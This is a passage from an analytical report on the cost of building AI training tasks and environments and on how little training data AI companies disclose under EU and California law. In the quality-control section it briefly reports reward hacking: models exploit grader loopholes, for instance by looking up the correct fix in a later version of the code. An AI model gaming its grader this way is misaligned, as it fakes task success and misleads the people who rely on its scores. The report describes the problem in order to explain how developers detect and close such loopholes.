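Automation could reduce the price of a training task far below $200. The cheapest examples are in coding, where public projects already contain bugs, fixes and tests. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports building tens of thousands of coding environments automatically for $19.66 each. Having a model attempt the problems to select those of suitable difficulty cost another $576,000, bringing the price to about $32 each. If every occupation's training tasks were that cheap, 1,000 per job task would cost less than $600 million.

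Simulated software can also be built automatically. In *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent explores a real website and builds a working copy, and another checks the copy and reports errors back. The recorded cost of the models averaged $2.63 per site across 84 sites, compared with about $20,000 for a copy from a vendor. The $2.63 excludes some model calls and all computing overhead, so the real cost is higher. After training on recordings of successful work in the copies, a 9-billion-parameter model scored about 6 to 13 percentage points higher on outside tests of web use.

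The copies look very accurate, even closer to the originals than copies that people had helped to build, but they work less well. They passed every check for 63% of the functions tested, against 77% for the human-assisted copies. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many environments are buggy websites that AI wrote quickly and are useless for training.

Writing the grader is harder to automate than copying a website. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody argued that a leading model can't reliably list its own mistakes, so a checklist it wrote might be half wrong, and training on it wouldn't work. An AI assistant can still make an expert much faster. If it cuts the work on a task from ten hours to two, the labor cost at $150 an hour falls from $1,500 to $300.

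Foody sells the experts' work and so has an interest in making this claim, but evidence from coding supports it. A year earlier, according to Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, developers could train models on tasks scraped from public projects, using the projects' own tests. Now that models can follow simple, precise instructions, they need tasks that require anticipating how people will use the software. In one test, models had to write a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld game console. Their programs usually started games correctly but failed during play, partly because the models never tried playing the games.

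Cheap automation therefore helps followers more than leaders. Foody agreed that a weaker model can learn from tasks written by a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* similarly suggests that a developer who waits long enough can have GPT-6 Astra build an environment for making slides instead of buying one. For the leader, AI-written tasks are most useful when answers are much easier to check than to find, as in math and some coding. Foody said this is also true of cybersecurity, where one agent can attack while another defends.

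### Quality control and the supply of experts

A company with enough money may still be unable to buy enough good tasks. The middle case requires 18 million tasks. If each takes six hours of expert time, that is 108 million hours, or about 54,000 people working full time for a year. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace Mercor alone would need about 11 years. Its output has been growing quickly, and it has several large competitors, so supplying that many hours isn't impossible.

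Barber and Denain's interviewees were more worried about managing the work. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but supervising them and checking their work was hard. A researcher wondered how a company could be sure its contractors weren't having a language model write the tasks. But Foody told an interviewer that demand for experts was three or four times what Mercor could supply, according to Dagens PS. These views are compatible if many people are qualified but few write tasks that pass review.

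The most serious defect is a grader that gives a high score when the model hasn't done the work. Models find such loopholes during training, a problem called reward hacking. For example, a model might look up the correct fix in a later version of the same code. One founder told Barber and Denain that closing the loopholes takes many rounds of revision. Mercor has a model attempt each task ten times, and then people and software check whether the scores match the quality of the answers. This work grows with the number of tasks, and every new kind of job brings new loopholes. A company that expanded from 50,000 tasks a month to 500,000 might pay more per task.

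### Tasks that become too easy

*The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025) compares doing taxes with teaching an AI to do them. People pay for tax preparation every year, but a developer pays to teach the AI only once. If that is right, the total cost is a one-time investment that a company can spread over many years of use.

An example in the same essay suggests that this may not be a one-time cost. Mercor had 100 people writing tasks to expose a model's mistakes in using a software tool. At first all of them could do it, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the model more tools and asked for tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again. Problems can become obsolete even before anyone trains on them. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, said he wrote problems that seemed certain to defeat every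 model for two years, but the latest ChatGPT then solved them in half an hour.

Tasks that models have mastered keep some value as training examples, but the tasks that replace them are longer and more expensive. Foody expects developers to want tasks that would take a person 100 or 1,000 hours. If writing a task takes as long as doing it, a 100-hour task costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. Writing 100 of these for each job task would cost $27 billion, compared with $0.36 billion in the smallest case, and writing 1,000 would cost $269 billion. Models might need fewer long tasks, since each contains many steps, but a single score at the end of a long task shows little about which steps were right.

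### Jobs that are more than their tasks

The cost model assumes that a system trained on all 20 of an occupation's tasks could do the job. But workers also decide which task to do next, notice when a request makes no sense, and deal with the people affected by their work. When Foody asks people what share of their tasks involves interacting with others, most say 60% or 70%. Foody guesses that only about 1% of tests measure interaction with others.

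GDPval leaves out much of the same work. Its tasks come with complete instructions, and it excludes work that needs extensive unwritten knowledge, private information, special software or communication between people. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the instructions, models did worse. A model could therefore match experts on every GDPval task and still be unable to replace an expert.

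Simulated colleagues would help, and Foody expects developers to start buying them, but they would make each environment more complicated and the grading less certain. The number of task combinations is also a problem, because twenty job tasks form 190 pairs. If a model needed separate practice at switching between the two tasks in each pair, there would be almost ten times as many things to teach.

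Skills specific to one workplace would affect the total even more. *Thoughts on AI progress* argued that most jobs consist largely of such skills, like judging one laboratory's slides. If so, a developer would have to multiply the cost by the number of workplaces instead of the number of occupations, which would be unaffordable at any plausible price per task. If a model can instead learn a workplace's habits from documents and a few weeks of corrections, the developer doesn't have to buy that training.

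### Which totals favor each account

A total below about $20 billion would strongly favor the pipeline account, if the resulting models could do the work reliably. OpenAI expects to spend about that much on research compute in 2026. Several companies could afford even the middle case, $22 billion to $61 billion, over a few years. Transfer between tasks would lower the cost further. If each training task covered five job tasks, the middle case would cost $4 billion to $12 billion.

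Totals in the hundreds of billions of dollars fit Millidge's account better, but the cost alone wouldn't prove it right. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. A one-time cost of $790 billion is about a quarter of that, so a company that could automate those jobs would have a good reason to spend the money. Millidge's account is stronger if the expense recurs, if good tasks take decades to make, or if the trained models still can't handle whole jobs.

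The total also depends on when companies buy. If they spread their purchases evenly over ten years and the full cost per training task, including compute, halves every year, they would pay about $160 billion, a fifth of the $790 billion total at today's prices. They would not save this money if tasks became longer and more expensive as fast as AI made them easier to write.

The cost of adding one more occupation is therefore more informative than the total. If a developer spent $50 million to make a model reliable at accounting and then $10 million to reach the same standard in insurance, the pipeline account would look right even if the first few jobs had been very expensive. If insurance and the next ten occupations each cost $50 million too, the evidence would favor Millidge's view.

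## What companies do not disclose, and what can be inferred

A developer that trained a model on accounting and then on insurance would know what each field had cost. Outsiders would see two benchmark scores and, at best, one total for research spending. Much of the uncertainty about what drives AI progress exists because only a few companies know facts like the cost of each field.

### The missing facts

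The table compares what each method needs with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about their leading models.

| Method | Facts it needs | What the companies publish |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fits | Parameters, tokens, compute, and the share of each kind of text | At most a very broad range for the amount of text |
| Crossed experiments | The corpus and the full recipe | Neither |
| Attributing RL gains | Tasks, RL compute and the starting model | That they used RL data |
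| Measuring transfer | Number of tasks in each field, and overlap with benchmarks | A few examples of fields, without counts |
| Growth accounting | Spending on each kind of data | No separate figure |
| Cost of covering occupations | Tasks and money needed to reach a given score | Nothing |

The most valuable undisclosed evidence is probably the companies' own ablations. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on data has a strong reason to test which datasets help, so several companies may already have a good answer to Millidge's question for their own models. Post-training compute is another serious gap. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho concludes that there is too little public data on it to estimate a growth trend.

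The documents that companies release with new models don't fill these gaps. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had only very brief descriptions of the training data.

The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data, including its size, its mix of subjects, and the main sources of licensed and synthetic material. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Tougher indicators explain part of the drop, but some companies also withdrew information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

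IBM scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), while a middle group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 36. Training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least. According to the project's website, Google and OpenAI scored zero for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the benchmarks it reports results on.

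The index covers each company's five largest sources of synthetic data and of new human-made data, but not the number of RL tasks in each field, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing those numbers.

### What European law has produced

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train any general-purpose model they offer in Europe. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

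The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which companies must use, covers every stage of training, including post-training, but requires little detail. For text, a company only has to say whether it used less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It doesn't have to reveal the mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets about how companies select data. But it must name any publicly available models it used to generate synthetic data, and summarize the main websites it crawled.

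Companies were slow to comply. More than six months after the template came out, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found that no major provider had published a summary. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

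The tracker grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro gets C+ and C. Small open developers do much better, and the French company Pleias gets A+ on both. In August, the AI Accountability Lab noted in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most didn't say which version of Common Crawl they used.

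OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names only one dataset, Common Crawl. OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some specialized models, partly for fields and tasks where data is scarce. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. The summary doesn't give the amount of synthetic data or office-work examples, or list the professions.

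Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, puts the model's training text in the same top range. It mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, again without counts, and doesn't name the models that produced the synthetic text. Anthropic collected some of the training data as late as July 2026, the month it released the model. Pre-training a large model usually takes months, so this late data probably went into post-training.

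Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers a whole family of models together, from Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It describes private datasets that cover educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. But readers can't tell what data Google added between one model and the next, which a study of progress would need.

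### California's law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is more demanding on paper. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes 12 topics that developers must cover, including the sources and purpose of their datasets, whether they used synthetic data, and the number of data points, which they may give as a range. The law covers systems released since January 2022 but sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair-competition law.

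In practice, developers have disclosed little. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together and gives the size of their training data only as "trillions of tokens". Anthropic's disclosure appeared to be entirely AI-generated, according to the writer Tyler Johnston in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on these two. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) at least distinguishes datasets the company commissioned from those it generated by distillation.

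Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, and an appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's arguments. They had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the law remains in effect. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The answer matters because a count for each dataset would be far more useful than one total for a whole company.

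### Could the summaries feed any of the methods?

Most methods for measuring progress can't be applied using only what companies disclose. The statistical fits, for example, need the number of training tokens. Thinking Machines, a smaller American developer, reported that its Inkling model has 41 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Willison (2026). The usual formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. If the company had reported only "more than 10 trillion" tokens, the estimate could have been 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for 10 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁵, for 100 trillion.

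A regression like that of Liu, Bertsch and colleagues needs the share of code, books and web pages in each corpus, which the summaries omit. The summaries' yes-or-no answers don't help much either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used synthetic data, and a feature that all their models share can't explain why one is better than another.

The names of the models that generated synthetic data are more useful. A researcher who wants to include the teacher models' compute in GPT-6 Astra's total now knows that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were among them, but would still need to know how much text each one generated to divide up their compute fairly.

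### Fully open models as substitutes

Ai2 publishes the parameters, training corpus, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, so anyone with enough computing power can run ablations on the data. Most of the controlled evidence about data comes from public corpora and models like these.

Developers that release a model's weights may still keep its training data secret. Wan and colleagues found that two open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 on the transparency index, while the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Many of the open-weight models behind Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag have secret training data, so fully open models probably trail by more.

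How closely fully open models resemble leading systems depends on the question. The direction of results about filtering web text probably carries over fairly well, because leading developers start from similar crawls, but the size of the gain may change with scale. Results about post-training are a worse guide, because the RL tasks that leading developers buy aren't public. Training a fully open model on a few thousand public tasks can't show the effect of training on hundreds of thousands of private ones.

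In principle, researchers could test whether a closed model's corpus resembles an open model's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the relationship between a model's loss on web text and its loss on benchmark answers depends mostly on its corpus. If the two models' losses fell on the same curve, their corpora would probably have similar effects. But this test requires the probabilities that the closed model assigns to given text, preferably before post-training, and companies rarely provide them. Liu and colleagues' method, which lets a model write freely and classifies the results, wouldn't work either, because a chat model's output reflects its post-training.

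### Court records, filings and leaks

Lawsuits sometimes produce exact numbers. In the copyright case that Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. At about 100,000 tokens each, seven million books would contain 0.7 trillion tokens, or at most 7% of a corpus of more than 10 trillion.

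That gives a sense of scale but little information about any particular model. The case was about copying, so the court had no reason to establish how many books went into each training run or how much they helped. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 mentions "acquired physical texts", which presumably means scanned books, but gives no amount.

Anthropic's financial filing has the opposite limitation, because it combines data with other spending. Leaks can be very specific but reveal little. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from Surge AI, of websites that contractors should use or avoid when helping to fine-tune Claude. The spreadsheet shows where some of the training examples came from, but not how many there were or how much they improved Claude.

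### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Researchers can also look for traces of training data in the model. A model usually assigns a higher probability, and so a lower loss, to text it trained on, so the simplest membership test flags a passage if the model's loss on it is low. But common phrases have low loss even if the model never trained on that passage. Better tests compare the loss with another model's, or look only at the most surprising words, which a model would be unlikely to predict unless it had trained on the passage.

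Researchers can measure the error rates of these tests on open models whose training corpora are known. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried several tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. A model with a huge corpus trains on most passages only a few times, and many passages it didn't train on overlap with ones it did. Some earlier tests looked much better because researchers compared older documents with newer ones, so the tests could succeed by detecting a document's age.

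Weak tests can't reliably estimate the makeup of a corpus either. Suppose a test flags a fraction *t* of the passages a model trained on and a fraction *u* of those it didn't. If it flags a fraction *f* of some collection, the share *s* of the collection that the model trained on is

s = (f − u) / (t − u)

If *t* is 12% and *u* is 10%, an error of one percentage point in *f* changes *s* by 50 points. If *t* were 60%, the same error would change *s* by only 2 points. The error rates also come from open models and may differ for a closed one.

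Tests for whether a model was trained on a benchmark can be more reliable. In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed comparing the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model was not trained on the file, that order should be no more probable than a random shuffle, so it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of 999 random shuffles.

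But the test detects only copies that preserve the order, so it would miss the much more common practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, which is training on other questions of the same kind. It also needs the model's probabilities. None of these tests is well suited to RL tasks, because RL mainly adjusts the probability of the model's own attempts, so the wording of the task may leave little trace. Reproducing a long, unusual passage word for word is strong evidence that the passage was in the model's training data, but failing to reproduce it is almost no evidence that it wasn't.

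### One gain with two explanations

Suppose a company releases a model that scores 22 points higher than its predecessor on a test of corporate law. The gain could reflect impressive transfer from other fields, or the company could have trained the model on law.

Mercor's experiment with GLM 4.7 shows how little direct training might be enough. Training on 1,800 professional tasks raised that model's score on corporate law by about 22 points. If we assume, for simplicity, that all the tasks were about law and that each added the same amount, the new model's gain could break down in any of these ways:

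| Law tasks in the training data | Points from direct training | Points left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 450 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| 900 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,800 | 22 | 0 |

Spending figures can't rule out the last row, because at the pace Foody described, a leading developer could buy 1,800 tasks from Mercor in about a day.

This uncertainty also makes it hard to estimate the cost of automating other jobs. The earlier estimate fell by four-fifths if each training task covered five job tasks. An outsider who can't distinguish the first row from the last has no good way to tell whether that reduction applies.

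Even a rough count of the law tasks used in training would help a lot. If the company disclosed that it had used fewer than 200, direct training on them would explain only about 2 points of the gain at that rate. This wouldn't prove transfer, since a larger model or a better corpus could account for the rest, but it would rule out the simplest alternative explanation.

### Why companies keep their data secret

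Companies keep their training data secret mainly because of competition. In its lawsuit, xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later argued that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. Barber and Denain report that developers build RL environments themselves instead of buying them partly to keep their training priorities confidential. This concern is reasonable if data drives much of the progress in AI.

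Copyright is another reason for companies not to disclose their training data. A company that publishes a list of books or websites gives their owners evidence for a lawsuit, and Anthropic's settlement shows how expensive that can be. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set. Security is also an argument against disclosure, since an attacker who knows exactly which sites a developer uses would know where to plant harmful text.

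These arguments are strongest against naming individual sources. Disclosing that 15% of a corpus is synthetic, or that a model trained on 40,000 legal tasks, doesn't identify a copyrighted book or a website to attack. Such figures would reveal something about the company's priorities, but rivals can already guess a good deal about those from its benchmark scores and from vendors that sell the same environments to several developers. Publishing the figures a year late would make them less useful to rivals.

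### What limited disclosure could include

A short set of aggregate figures would improve most of the methods:

- the share of training tokens from web pages, code, books and synthetic text
- compute for pre-training and for post-training
- the number of RL tasks in each broad field, with the compute spent on them
- the benchmarks for which the developer trained on similar questions

The compute figures matter because task counts are easy to manipulate. One program can generate a million arithmetic puzzles, while an expert might need ten hours to write a single legal task. A company could also split one long task into twenty short ones. Compute by field is harder to inflate, but a hard task can use a lot of compute without improving the model much.

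Aggregate figures still wouldn't show what caused a gain. To find out, an outside evaluator could supervise ablations on the company's own data. The company would train one small model on all the data and others that each leave out one field, and the evaluator would publish only the changes in scores. With ten fields and three seeds for each version, this would take 33 runs. At 10²² FLOP and $21,000 per run, pre-training would cost about $700,000, and RL would cost extra. In the law example, the evaluator could remove the law tasks and see how much of the 22-point gain remained.

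The evaluator would need enough access to check that the company had removed all the field's data, including legal material labeled as something else. Results from small models could also be misleading, as the Canon layer experiments showed, so the company should repeat at least one ablation at a larger scale.

Regulators could get the aggregate figures without a new kind of law. California already requires companies to disclose the number of data points, and the AI Accountability Lab expects the EU's AI Office to revise its template over time. It would be a modest change to split the template's top range, which now covers anything over 10 trillion tokens, and add a line for the share of synthetic data. Companies would probably be more resistant to disclosing counts of RL tasks by field, because these come closest to revealing what they plan to sell next.
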